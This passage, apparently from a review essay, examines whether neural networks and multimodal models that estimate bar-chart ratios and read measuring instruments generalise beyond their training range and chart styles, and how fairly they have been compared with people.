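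The maps are also coarse. ResNet152 reduces a 150 by 150 pixel chart to a grid of about 5 by 5, so each position covers roughly 30 by 30 pixels, while the bars are only a few pixels wide. Even a map centred on the right bars might overlap with them by only about a third. But coarseness alone would not reduce the overlap to zero.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation depends on Grad-CAM being accurate and that researchers disagree about how well such methods work. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* avoided visual explanations, partly because they are not quantitative and people may interpret them differently.

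In a more direct test, Cui and colleagues added a mask to each chart, an extra image layer in which the target bars were white and everything else was black. After training with the masks, the heat maps overlapped much more with the bars, and the network became less sensitive to most changes in appearance, including the background colour. Difficulty in separating the bars from their surroundings therefore probably contributed to the errors caused by those changes.

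With the mask, the network's typical error on unfamiliar lengths (values below 10 and above 93) was still about 4.7 percentage points. The mask marked exactly which pixels belonged to the bars, so a failure to find them cannot explain the remaining error. The network also stayed sensitive to the bars' width and outlines, both of which change the mask's shape.

The results for bar width also rule out the possibility that the unmasked networks simply compared the areas of the two bars. Bars of equal width have areas in proportion to their heights, so a network could estimate the ratio of their heights from the ratio of their areas. Widening both bars by the same amount leaves the ratio of areas unchanged, but the unmasked networks made large errors when the width changed.

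## What does the comparison with people show?

Networks trained on values from the whole scale are three to four times as accurate as people at estimating ratios. Networks trained on only the lowest values can look about as accurate as people on average, although they are much better inside their training range and worse outside it.

### The two comparisons

*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* compares its networks with two groups of people. For the ratio experiment, 63 volunteers took part on LabintheWild, a website for online studies. Each did five practice charts with feedback and then judged 25 more without it, five of each type in random order. They spent an average of ten seconds on each chart. For the height experiment, the researchers reused 4,903 judgments that Justin Talbot, Vidya Setlur and Anushka Anand had collected from 50 people for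 an earlier study of bar charts.

The networks with the most training values used every value not reserved for testing or validation. This gave them 56 ratio bins or 48 heights, twice as many as in the sampling experiments. The table shows mean absolute errors.

| Observer | Ratio experiment | Height experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, all available values | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Networks, random half of them | 0.011 | 0.027 |
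| Networks, lowest half of them | plotted only | 0.059 |
| People | 0.056 | 0.058 |

The two middle rows are VGG19's results from the sampling experiments. The top row probably averages VGG19 with the less accurate ResNet50, since the statistical tests include about as many data points as the two architectures would supply together. Including ResNet50 in the average could explain why doubling the number of ratio bins seems to increase the error slightly.

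The lowest-only networks ranked significantly ahead of people on ratios and significantly behind them on heights. But VGG19's error on heights was only 0.1 percentage points larger than people's. If the test also included ResNet50, its inclusion would help explain the significant difference on heights.

The researchers also describe the networks as less uncertain than people. On type 1 charts in the ratio experiment, the 95% confidence interval was 0.007 for people and 0.002 for networks. But this interval narrows as the number of judgments grows, so it doesn't measure how much observers vary. People's interval was 0.004 in the height experiment, which had about three times as many judgments, and the larger sample alone would account for the narrower interval.

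### How an average can hide the failure

The lowest-only networks' average error mixes two very different results, since only about half of the test values lay inside their training range:

average error = share inside × error inside + share outside × error outside

On heights, VGG19 missed by 2.5 percentage points inside the range and by about 9.3 points outside it, while people missed by 5.8 points. If those two errors stayed the same, the ranking would depend on how many test charts lay outside the range:

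| Share of test charts outside the range | Network's average error | Compared with people (5.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.2 points | Better |
| 50% | 5.9 points | About equal |
| 75% | 7.6 points | Worse |

The same calculation helps explain why the two experiments gave different rankings. On ratios, the lowest-only networks missed by 0.8 points inside the range, so they could miss by up to 10.4 points on the other half of the charts, nearly twice the human error, and still tie with people overall. On heights, they were less accurate inside the range, so they would fall behind people if they missed by more than 9.1 points outside it, and they missed by about 9.3.

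When the researchers plotted the errors case by case, the networks did better than people except where the lowest-only networks were tested outside their training range. The researchers therefore recommend reporting accuracy for individual cases as well as averages.

Trimming can hide the failure even more thoroughly, because the MLAE leaves out the quarter of judgments with the largest errors. Suppose a network misses by 1 point on 15 familiar charts and by 30 points on five unfamiliar ones, while a person misses by 5 points on all 20. The MLAE would leave out all five of the network's large errors, and the network would score better than the person.

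| Observer | Mean absolute error | MLAE | Typical error according to the MLAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.25 points | 0.17 | 1 point |
| Person | 5 points | 2.36 | 5 points |

The network does worse than people by the first measure. It does far better by the second because trimming removes all five charts on which it failed. If half the charts were unfamiliar, trimming would still remove the worst half of the unfamiliar ones.

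The researchers say that they used the MLAE for ratios, to match earlier studies, and the mean absolute error for heights. But the ratio errors they report, 0.056 and 0.013, can't be MLAE scores, because both would then mean a typical error of about 0.9 points, and people would be almost as accurate as the networks. They must be plain averages, but the ranking may still come from the MLAE. In that case, the lowest-only networks could have ranked ahead of people on ratios even if their plain average error was larger than people's.

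### Did people and networks judge the same charts?

Jiang and colleagues wrote in their 2022 abstract that the models took the same tests as people, but the later paper describes no separate test of the networks on the charts shown to people. It says the comparison reused networks and conditions from the sampling experiments, where test ratios could range from 0.06 to 0.99. People in the ratio experiment judged ratios between 0.18 and 0.85.

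Using the same charts for people and networks would probably have affected the two rankings in opposite ways. The ratios shown to people fell into seven groups. Only three of these were above the lowest-only range, and none was higher than 0.85, so the networks would have had fewer and less extreme unfamiliar ratios to judge.

In the height data, the taller bar was 50, 100 or 150 pixels high in an image of 200 pixels. At the networks' image size, these heights become 25, 50 and 75 pixels, and two of the three are above the lowest-only limit of about 45 pixels. With two-thirds of the charts outside the range, VGG19 would have an average error of about 7 points and fall further behind people.

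The researchers criticise Haehn and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that a comparison with people may be unfair if the test sets differ. This problem probably doesn't explain the large advantage of the well-supplied networks, since their test covered a wider range of ratios and included shorter bars, but it could easily affect the ranking of the lowest-only networks.

The paper's own counts also disagree in several places:

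- The abstract gives 6,825 human trials, but the two data sets listed in the appendix add up to 6,478.
- The appendix says that the researchers excluded seven of the 63 volunteers as outliers. The stated total of 1,575 trials equals 63 × 25, so it still includes them.
- The main text describes 45 pairs of heights, while the appendix describes 39 pairs in seven groups of ratios. The ratios listed in the main text fit the 39 pairs.

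None of these discrepancies could produce a fourfold difference in accuracy. But the exclusions would affect the human average because they removed people with unusually large errors. There was no similar exclusion for the networks.

### Who had the advantage?

The networks had far more practice than the volunteers. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 60,000 training charts would need about 167 hours to judge them all once. The volunteers also had to switch between five chart types and were asked to judge quickly, so their errors partly reflect haste.

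People had other advantages. They had spent their lives judging lengths, and the instructions told them what to estimate. The networks started from random weights and had to learn the task from the answers. The volunteers' charts were also at least 300 pixels high on the screen, three times the height of the networks' images.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a given test (performance). Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support in a puppet show, as if surprised. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

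Someone who glances at a bar chart and misjudges a ratio by five points can still know exactly what a ratio is, and could work it out with a ruler and a calculator. The networks' advantage on familiar charts is therefore evidence that they measure more precisely, but not that they understand ratios better.

Firestone proposes three ways to make such comparisons fairer, and each suggests a test with bar charts:

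- Give machines human limits. Researchers could blur the charts to match human eyesight before a network processes them. This might also make it less sensitive to an outline one pixel thicker.
- Give people machine limits. They could practise for hours with feedback, but only on charts with low ratios.
- Adapt the task to each kind of observer, even if this means using different images.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) show in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* how much the choice of images can affect the comparison. Ullman and colleagues had earlier cropped photographs until people could barely recognise the objects. One further small cut reduced the share of people who recognised the object by 0.71 on average. The drop for machines on the same crops was only 0.14, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision used features that the machines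 lacked. Funke and colleagues instead selected crops that a network could barely recognise. The network's drop was then 0.99, so the apparent difference had come largely from using crops selected for people.

The 2018 bar-chart experiment had a similar problem, because it trained networks from scratch on ten bar heights chosen to test people who already knew how to compare lengths.

The networks still make errors outside the training range under fairer conditions. Poor visual precision is an unlikely cause, because tall bars are easier to measure than short ones. The output format is not the cause either, since networks trained on the full range could give high answers accurately. The obvious remaining difference is that people had compared tall bars and nearly equal lengths before the experiment, while the lowest-only networks had not. The comparison therefore can't show that human vision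 would extrapolate better after equally narrow experience.

Funke and colleagues make a similar argument about deciding whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim and colleagues had found that several CNNs stayed near chance on such problems, which people learn from a few examples. Firestone treats this as a difference between people and CNNs that remained after a fair comparison. But Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise photographs, trained it on 28,000 examples per problem, and reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the test collection. Firestone cites an early version of their work but describes the solution as inefficient brute force.

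When trained on only 1,000 examples, the network was still worse at same-different problems than at spatial ones. Funke and colleagues argue that even this doesn't show a difference from human vision, because nobody knows how many examples a person without a lifetime of seeing would need.

### What would be out-of-distribution for a person?

The drawing program defines what is in-distribution for a network, but nobody has a comparable record of the lengths, proportions and charts that a person has seen. A bar height missing from the practice charts may still be familiar to the person. In the online study, none of the ten test heights appeared in the practice charts, so all ten were new by the rule used for networks, but there is little reason to expect an adult to find a 38-pixel bar unfamiliar.

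Funke and colleagues compared people and a network on a change of this kind. The task was to tell closed outlines from open ones among other scattered lines. On images like those used for training, the network, a ResNet-50, was right 99.95% of the time. People did a slightly different task, choosing which of two images contained the closed outline, and were right about 88% of the time.

The network was trained only on images with black lines, and its accuracy fell to roughly chance when the lines changed colour. It also failed when they changed width. People, who have seen lines of many colours, were right about 91% of the time with white lines, and the change from black made no noticeable difference to them.

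A drop in human accuracy doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar. Cui and colleagues found that people did worse on bars outside the networks' training range, but very short bars are hard to compare however many of them a person has seen.

Researchers could make the test fairer by teaching people an invented scale. For example, participants could learn with feedback which made-up number goes with each of several low ratios, then estimate the numbers for high ones. Their experience of length would still help them, but they could not already know the answers. None of these chart studies included such a test.

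Researchers can also easily score a network against an inflated idea of human ability, as if people made no mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". VGG19's average error on heights outside its training range was large compared with its error on familiar heights, but only about 1.6 times the error of the people in the comparison.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

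The researchers also checked whether people and networks made larger errors in the same cases. The correlation was 0.01 in the ratio experiment and −0.02 in the height experiment, and neither differed significantly from zero. These must be correlations between errors, because the estimates themselves would be strongly correlated if both followed the true ratio. They therefore can't be compared with the correlations above 0.99 in the sampling experiments, which are between networks' estimates.

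A correlation near zero is some evidence that the two kinds of observer have different weaknesses, but random variation can produce the same result. A standard formula in statistics gives the effect:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of people's errors × reliability of networks' errors)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in errors that would recur if the test were repeated. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks were remarkably consistent with one another, unlike people. If the reliability were 0.9 for networks and 0.1 for people, an underlying correlation of 0.5 between their errors would be measured as only 0.15. Correlating the errors of two separate groups of people would show how much agreement to expect. The result is even harder to interpret if people and networks judged different charts, because researchers could then match the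 errors only by ratio or height.

Even a reliable correlation of zero wouldn't prove that the methods differ. Two people who measure a table with tape measures use the same method, but their small reading errors are unrelated. A high correlation wouldn't prove that the methods are the same either, since misreading a short bar by one pixel distorts the ratio for any observer.

The ranking of chart types by accuracy was similar for people and networks. In the ratio experiment, types 1, 2 and 4 were in the most accurate group and type 5 was in the least accurate group, both for people and for VGG19 networks trained on random ratios. Chart type accounted for about 28% of the variation in people's errors and 7% of the variation in those networks' errors. It had no detectable effect on the errors of networks trained on random heights.

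Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the thing judged. If errors in judging height grow in the same way, doubling the height of both bars leaves the error in their ratio unchanged. The networks had larger errors on short bars, and *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* contrasts this with human perception, which it describes as following Weber's law. But Jiang and colleagues had tested for the law in 2022 and found it in neither networks nor people, so the contrast is uncertain.

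Testing which changes in an image cause errors can reveal more about a method than a single correlation can. For the closed-outline task, Funke and colleagues also trained a network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small for it to follow a whole outline. It was still right almost 90% of the time, about as often as people. It apparently relied on the loose ends of short lines, which occurred only in open outlines in the training images.

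The researchers then added short lines to the surroundings, so that loose ends no longer indicated the answer. Both networks had done well on the original images, but on the new ones the patch-based network failed while the ordinary ResNet-50 remained accurate. The ResNet-50 therefore could not have depended heavily on loose ends.

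## Do more varied data, other architectures or general-purpose models remove the failure?

More varied training data removes the failure for the kinds of variation it contains, but mostly not for others. Changing the architecture has not produced reliable extrapolation so far. Large general-purpose models handle changes in appearance much better than the CNNs of 2018 did, but they still make many errors when a question requires measuring. It is also hard to tell which test images are new to them.

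### Training on altered charts

The most direct remedy is data augmentation, which adds the troublesome alterations to the training set. Cui and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on charts with various combinations of their alterations. To vary bar length and width together, the program drew values between 1 and 100 and picked a random width between 4 and 8 pixels. The researchers then tested each network on charts with the same alterations and on charts with different ones.

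The networks handled the alterations they had trained on, as well as moved titles, which had already done little harm before. They did badly on other alterations missing from their training, especially when the marking dots moved.

Values below 10 and above 93 had caused errors close to those from guessing on grouped charts, but the networks handled these values once training included them. The images must therefore contain enough information, and the architecture must be able to use it. Because these networks no longer had to extrapolate, the experiment gives no reason to expect better results on a range still missing from training.

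Cui and colleagues conclude that augmentation cannot close the gap between networks and people, because nobody can train a network on every possible change. But the number of combinations is probably not the main obstacle, because a network may not need an example of each one. Eight properties with seven settings each would give nearly six million combinations. In the line-length experiment, networks learned to handle four kinds of variation at once from the same 60,000 drawings.

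The harder problem is that someone has to think of each property in advance. A list that covers colours, widths and outlines may leave out hatched bars, drop shadows and blurry scans. This is a bigger problem for someone who collects charts from the web than for a company that only reads charts from its own software and can list every style the software produces.

MIT describes a much larger dataset, ChartNet, which contains more than a million synthetic charts. A single starting chart can yield hundreds of variations, and an automatic check confirms that each chart's code runs and its image is clean. Training on such a varied collection makes a network less likely to meet a style unlike any it has seen. Size alone does not help with a range shift, though, because a million charts with values between 10 and 93 still contain no bar with a value of 5. The training values need to span the whole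 scale, as they do in coverage sampling.

### From drawn instruments to photographs

Training on varied synthetic images can also help with real photographs, but the benefit depends on the training method. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read instruments such as thermometers, rulers and pressure gauges. Their program generates images of 39 instruments with varied scales, units, materials, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. They used 3,900 of these images to further train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained vision-language model.

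They compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the right answer, with or without a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

R = 0.9 × (1 if the value and unit are right, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0)

The table shows the percentage of correct readings.

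| Training | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None on instruments | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| Supervised, answers only | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, with explanations | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 19.7 |

All three kinds of training improved accuracy on the synthetic images. Both supervised versions made the model worse on photographs, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting to synthetic patterns. Testing the model only on new images from the same program would have missed this decline. Reinforcement learning improved both scores, but by only 5 points on photographs, compared with 24 on synthetic images.

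Reinforcement learning also reduced the model's bias toward round numbers. Before this training, the model gave answers such as 10 and 20 far too often, although the true readings were spread fairly smoothly. It apparently relied on how common numbers are in text as well as on the picture.

### Marking the bars

Cui and colleagues also tried the mask described earlier, an extra image layer that marks the two target bars. It reduced the effect of background and bar colour, but not of bar width or outline width.

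The mask also helped with unfamiliar bar lengths but didn't solve the problem. The MLAE was 2.28 (about 4.7 percentage points) with the mask, compared with more than 4.0 (16 points) on grouped charts without it.

The network needed the bars' full outlines. With a complete mask, removing the dots from the chart made no difference. When the extra layer contained only the dots, training failed to converge. When it contained a small blurred spot on each bar, the MLAE was 4.32, an error of about 20 points. These results are surprising because the ordinary networks had learned to find the bars from dots in the chart itself.

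A perfect mask is also rarely available. Another program would have to find the bars, and a new background or outline could make that program fail instead.

### Building in a symmetry

A symmetry is a change to the input that should have a known effect on the output. Convolutional layers have one built in, since shifting the image shifts their outputs by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges and from pooling. The lines that moved sideways suggest that the network's final layers can undo this advantage.

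For ratios, the useful symmetry is vertical stretching. If S(k) stretches both bars by a factor k, the right answer stays the same:

f(S(k) applied to the chart) = f(chart)

A network that followed this rule and gave 50% for bars of 20 and 40 pixels would also give 50% for bars of 40 and 80 pixels, even if training contained no bars that tall. VGG19 failed in this case in the height experiment.

However, stretching a chart scales both bars together, so it cannot turn a ratio of 30% into an unfamiliar one such as 90%. A network with this symmetry could still learn the capped division described earlier, which is right for ratios up to 52% and wrong above that.

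The symmetry is also only approximate in real images. Stretching a 5-pixel bar by 30% gives 6.5 pixels, which has to be rounded in a black-and-white image. A taller bar in a real chart doesn't come with taller letters or a thicker axis, so the rule would have to apply only to the bars, which again requires finding them.

Tests on other quantities give little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will solve the problem in general. Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches to estimating size, position and other settings, with different architectures and types of supervision, and none solved extrapolation.

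### Starting from photographs

Pretraining means training a network on one large dataset before adapting it to the target task. Cui and colleagues did not try it, because Haehn and colleagues had reported poor results for CNNs pretrained on photographs. Those results may have been poor because naming objects and measuring them require different information. A dog is still a dog when it takes up twice as much of the picture, so a network trained to name dogs can discard information about size that a measuring task needs.

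Poonam and colleagues tested pretraining on three vision transformers. In a transformer, every patch of the image takes in information from other patches. If patch i is represented by a list of numbers, its new representation is a weighted average:

new representation of patch i = Σ (weight of patch j for patch i) × (content of patch j)

The network computes the weights from the patches themselves. This could help it compare two distant bars, because information does not have to pass through all the patches between them. But the basic version also adds a learned code for each patch's position. If a marked bar reaches a part of the image that was always white in training, it may therefore cause the same trouble as in a CNN.

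The three networks were the basic vision transformer, which has about 6 million adjustable weights; CvT, which adds convolutions and has 20 million; and Swin, which limits most comparisons to small windows and has 27 million. The table shows their average MLAE with random starting weights and after pretraining on photographs.

| Network | Nine simple tasks, random start | Nine simple tasks, pretrained | Bar charts, random start | Bar charts, pretrained |
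|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.77 | 2.01 | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| CvT | 4.42 | 1.70 | 5.34 | 4.77 |
| Swin | 0.95 | 2.15 | 4.72 | 4.70 |

The human baseline, from Haehn and colleagues' study, was 3.16 on the simple tasks and 2.01 on the bar charts. Pretraining helped two of the transformers on the simple tasks and hurt the third. On the bar charts, none of the three did better than guessing (about 4.7), with or without pretraining. Quadrupling the training data didn't help either.

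These bar-chart results are weak evidence about what transformers can do, because all the networks used the optimiser and the ten bar heights with which CNNs had also failed. Patch size may also have been part of the problem. When the researchers gave the basic transformer smaller patches, 8 pixels wide, its MLAE on bar charts fell from 5.05 to 2.14, close to the human score. The same change made it worse on the other tasks, and the researchers write in their discussion that smaller patches did not improve performance. The bar-chart figure could be a fluke or a misprint, but the experiment is worth repeating.

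The comparison on bar charts measured only accuracy. For the simple drawings, Poonam and colleagues also tested Swin on data that deliberately differed from its training data, using the same kind of grid that Haehn and colleagues had used for lines. Swin's errors rose consistently when the test contained variation that training had lacked, most of all for position and length, so changing from a CNN to a transformer did not remove this failure.

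### Fixed features instead of learned ones

Another way to limit what a network can learn is to fix its features in advance. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, used a model of early human vision that reduces an image to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly edges of each orientation occur at each scale. They trained only a linear classifier on these statistics to decide which of two scatterplots showed the stronger correlation.

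The classifier's accuracy closely matched that of people in an earlier experiment, although it had trained only on the correct answers, not on human judgments. When the correlation was about 0.4, both needed the plots' correlations to differ by roughly 0.1 to be right 75% of the time. Both could detect smaller differences as the correlation rose.

Training only a classifier on fixed features leaves fewer ways to fit accidental pixel patterns. This may help with some changes in how the plots look, but Reda and colleagues did not test that, since their test plots came from the same program as the training plots, with new random points. Training the classifier on weak correlations and testing it on strong ones would show whether fixed features help when correlations fall outside the training range.

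### Much larger collections of images

The biggest improvement in handling appearance shifts came with much larger training sets. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) re-examined whether networks handle distorted images as well as people do. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 participants and tested networks that differed from standard CNNs in architecture, training objective or training set size. The training sets ranged from about a million images to a billion.

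The best models were more accurate than people on most of the unfamiliar image sets, reversing the 2018 result. The models still made mistakes on different images from people, and most tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Larger training sets often made their mistakes more like people's.

That comparison included CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text from the web. Training on such collections has since become common, so Li and colleagues needed the newer distortions described earlier.

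This progress concerns appearance shifts in object recognition. A distorted photograph of a chair should still be labelled "chair", which was already a possible answer in training. In a measuring task, a range shift can require a number that was never a correct answer in training, or a familiar number for lengths that never occurred there. Accuracy on distorted photographs is poor evidence of how well a network will handle either case.

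### The first tests of multimodal models on graphical perception

General-purpose vision-language (multimodal) models can attempt the bar-chart task without special training. In *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Llama 3.2-Vision on Cleveland and McGill's tasks. They also trained versions of the Llama model on 5,000 images per task. Each test used 55 new images from the same generator. The human baseline for bar charts came from Cleveland and McGill's 51 participants and a later online study with 50.

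On the five types of bar chart, the models without extra training scored between −1.85 and −1.61, and the Llama versions with extra training scored between −1.63 and −1.48. People had scored between 1.25 and 2.72. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models outperform people on this task.

That conclusion probably comes from mixing up units. The human errors are in percentage points, but the models' prompts called for answers on a scale such as 0 to 1. The models' mean absolute errors were between 0.17 and 0.29. If those were percentage points, they would amount to a tiny fraction of a pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, they equal 17 to 29 percentage points.

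A calculation supports the second reading. With errors measured on the 0-to-1 scale, a model that answers 0.5 to every chart would have an MLAE of about −1.5 if the true ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about −1.9 if they run only from 0.17 to 0.83. The reported scores fall almost exactly in this range, so these models may have been close to guessing.

Jenna Kang, Grace Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception: Alignment of Vision-Language Models to Human Performance*, tested a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on 315 charts from seven tasks and compared its results with those of people in the same two earlier studies. With the standard designs, and with prompts that referred to colours or asked for explanations, the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for the model (a correlation of 0.90). Changing a chart's design but not its numbers lowered the model's accuracy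 by up to 41%. The model did better, for example, when the segments of a chart were visually distinct.

These design changes resemble the appearance shifts that Cui and colleagues tested. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which designs the model was trained on, so the drop could have occurred because the designs were unfamiliar or because they were harder to read.

All these models are now several generations old, and their scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

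### Current models on charts and rulers

Newer models have nearly solved the standard chart tests. Surge AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, says that the leading models score around 90% on CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers, and that several exceed 80% on ChartMuseum. *ChartMuseum* originally reported that models at the time got much worse as synthetic charts became visually more complex, while people remained accurate.

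Surge AI built a harder test, Chartography, from charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, contour maps and children's growth charts. Experts wrote the questions and set an accepted range for each answer. For the median height of a four-year-old girl, the model has to answer between 100 and 101 cm. At launch the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Surge AI's leaderboard now gives these scores:

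| Model | Score on Chartography |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% |

The improvement is large, but Surge AI gives no human score, so the test can't show whether these models read charts better than professionals. When Surge AI analyzed the models available at launch, it found that a common error was following the right curve but misjudging its height, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low. Longer reasoning often didn't correct the mistake.

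Extrapolating from a chart gave the wrong answer to one question, which asked for the size of a stone apron below a drainage pipe. The water flow was below the range plotted for that pipe. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in such cases, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart.

*StateBind* (Mu and Zheng, 2026) tests measuring more directly. It uses photographs of instruments from Lin and colleagues' collection and has models choose between two readings, one right and the other off by one, two or four marks on the scale. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first of three conditions, the models received only the photograph and the two readings. The second added a description of the scale, including its unit, its direction and the value of each small mark. In the third, lines drawn on the photograph showed where each reading would lie.

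| Model | Numbers only | Scale described | Positions drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 66.9% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.3% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 73.5% | 74.1% | 90.1% |

Describing the scale made little difference, but drawing the positions helped all three models. Their main difficulty was apparently finding where a given number lies on the photographed scale. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did better even with numbers only, scoring 81.9%, and reached 91.9% with the positions drawn. The other models in that comparison did not match it even with extra reasoning.

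Rulers were especially difficult because a length depends on two endpoints. On the 22 photographs with a question about length, the three models in the table were right 49% to 58% of the time with numbers alone, which is close to guessing. Drawing the positions raised accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points. Telling two of the models to read both ends and subtract left most of the problem unsolved.

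Estimating a bar ratio also takes two measurements and a division, so the ruler result suggests that a general-purpose model could struggle with bar ratios too, especially on charts without printed values. But clean, computer-drawn bars are easier to measure than objects in photographs, and the ruler test did not include the newest models in the Chartography ranking.

### Measuring in explicit steps

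A more promising route to extrapolation is to separate finding the marks from calculating the answer. Mu and Zheng ask one model to locate the scale marks and the point to be read, then use a formula to work out where any value v should lie:

position of v = position of a labelled mark + (v − value of that mark) / (value per small mark) × (pixels per small mark)

Suppose the 38 °C mark of a thermometer lies at pixel 400, and the small marks are 0.1 °C and 12 pixels apart. A reading of 38.5 °C should then lie at 400 + 5 × 12 = 460. The formula isn't limited to a training range, so it works equally well for 42 °C, even if no earlier photograph showed that temperature.

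The formula's measurements can still be wrong. If the program estimates the spacing between small marks as 12.6 pixels instead of 12, the position of 38.5 °C is off by a quarter of the true spacing, and the position of 42 °C by twice the true spacing. This error also grows with distance, but from the labelled mark rather than from the edge of a training range, and measuring the spacing more accurately reduces it everywhere.

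The models often got these measurements wrong. Doubao located the point to be read to within one small mark in 63% of the photographs, but placed the scale that accurately in only 24%. Mu and Zheng therefore combined two models' measurements in all four possible ways and had a third model check them. They accepted an answer only if all four combinations agreed and the two candidate readings were at least four marks apart. The accepted answers were right 92% of the time, but they covered only about 10% of the test questions.

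Older systems for reading dials also work in explicit steps, such as finding the gauge, the pointer and the printed numbers. Lin and colleagues confirmed that two of these systems worked on the test images originally used for them. On the new collection of dial photographs, one read 12% of the values correctly and the other 4%. The learned components that find the parts of the gauge had failed, so the readings were calculated from unreliable inputs. Explicit steps can remove the range shift from the calculation, but appearance shifts can still make the system fail.

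The bar-chart task is much easier in this respect. A program written for the chart's style can count the pixel rows in each marked bar and divide one count by the other. It will be right for bars of 40 and 80 pixels even if its author has tested only a few bars. A general-purpose model that can run code could write such a program for each new style. Testing this approach on altered charts, with heights and ratios chosen across the whole scale, would show how far it removes both kinds of failure.

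### When nobody knows what the model trained on

The studies in this section test different things. Only some of them compare performance inside and outside a known training distribution:

| Study | What it tested | Deliberate shift from known training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | CNNs with augmentation or masks | Yes, in values and appearance |
| Poonam and colleagues | Vision transformers | Yes for simple drawings, no for bar charts |
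| Lin and colleagues | A vision-language model trained further on synthetic instruments | Yes, from the added synthetic images to photographs |
| Reda and colleagues | A classifier on fixed image statistics | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Multimodal models on graphical perception | No |
| Jenna Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini on altered designs | No, the original training data are unknown |
| Mu and Zheng | Multimodal models on photographed scales | No |
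| Surge AI | Multimodal models on professional charts | No |

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training data as well as the image. For a CNN trained on 60,000 charts, researchers can check whether any marked bar was taller than 45 pixels. The companies behind most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a particular style, range of values or test question.

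This makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. A model may score well on an unusual chart because it learned a rule that extends to new cases, or because it trained on many charts of that kind. It may score poorly because the chart was unfamiliar, or because charts of that kind are difficult however often a model has trained on them.

Comparing a public test with a newer version gives some indication. Mercor, a company that also tests AI models, extended CharXiv and published scores on both versions:

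| Model | Original CharXiv | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

All four models lost between 9 and 12 percentage points. This could be because they were familiar with the original questions, which have been public for some time, or because the new questions are harder. Testing people on both sets would help to separate these explanations. If people found the sets equally hard, familiarity would be the more likely cause.

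Researchers can regain some control by training an open model further on data they choose, as Lin and colleagues did. Even then, they know only what data the model saw in that last stage of training. If they trained it on charts with ratios below 50% and it then did well on ratios above 50%, it could have seen those higher ratios in its earlier training.

The invented scale suggested earlier for people would also make this test cleaner. Its rule would have to be simple enough that the low ratios clearly imply one continuation. Otherwise, a wrong answer could be as reasonable as the right one.

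## Does the failure show that the network has not learned the quantity?

A network that makes errors on unfamiliar bar heights may still have learned to judge ratios, because every measuring instrument has a limited range. Errors caused by a slightly thicker outline are better evidence that the networks Cui and colleagues tested had not learned to judge ratios.

### The argument and who accepts it

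The case against the networks is short:

1. Whoever has learned to judge ratios can judge any legible pair of bars.
2. The network cannot judge some legible pairs.
3. So the network has not learned to judge ratios.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Cui and colleagues accept it, writing that their networks "have not truly learned how to solve the ratio estimation task correctly", despite almost perfect scores on familiar charts. They give two reasons. First, most visual properties affected the answers, including properties that have nothing to do with the marked bars. Second, accuracy was about the same for all five chart types on familiar charts but very different on altered ones. The second reason is weaker, because the same alteration may change some types of chart more than others.

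The first premise follows from how Schott and colleagues define success. A network f that has learned the mechanism should reverse the drawing program, so that f(x) = y for every image x drawn with settings y. Training checks this only for the settings in the training images. They treat correct answers on other settings as necessary for having learned the mechanism, and conclude that none of their models had learned it.

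*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* does not address this question. It describes how the error grows with the distance between training and test values, which may be all a user needs to decide when to trust an answer. But this distance depends only on the values, so it gives no reason to expect errors when the test images have thicker outlines.

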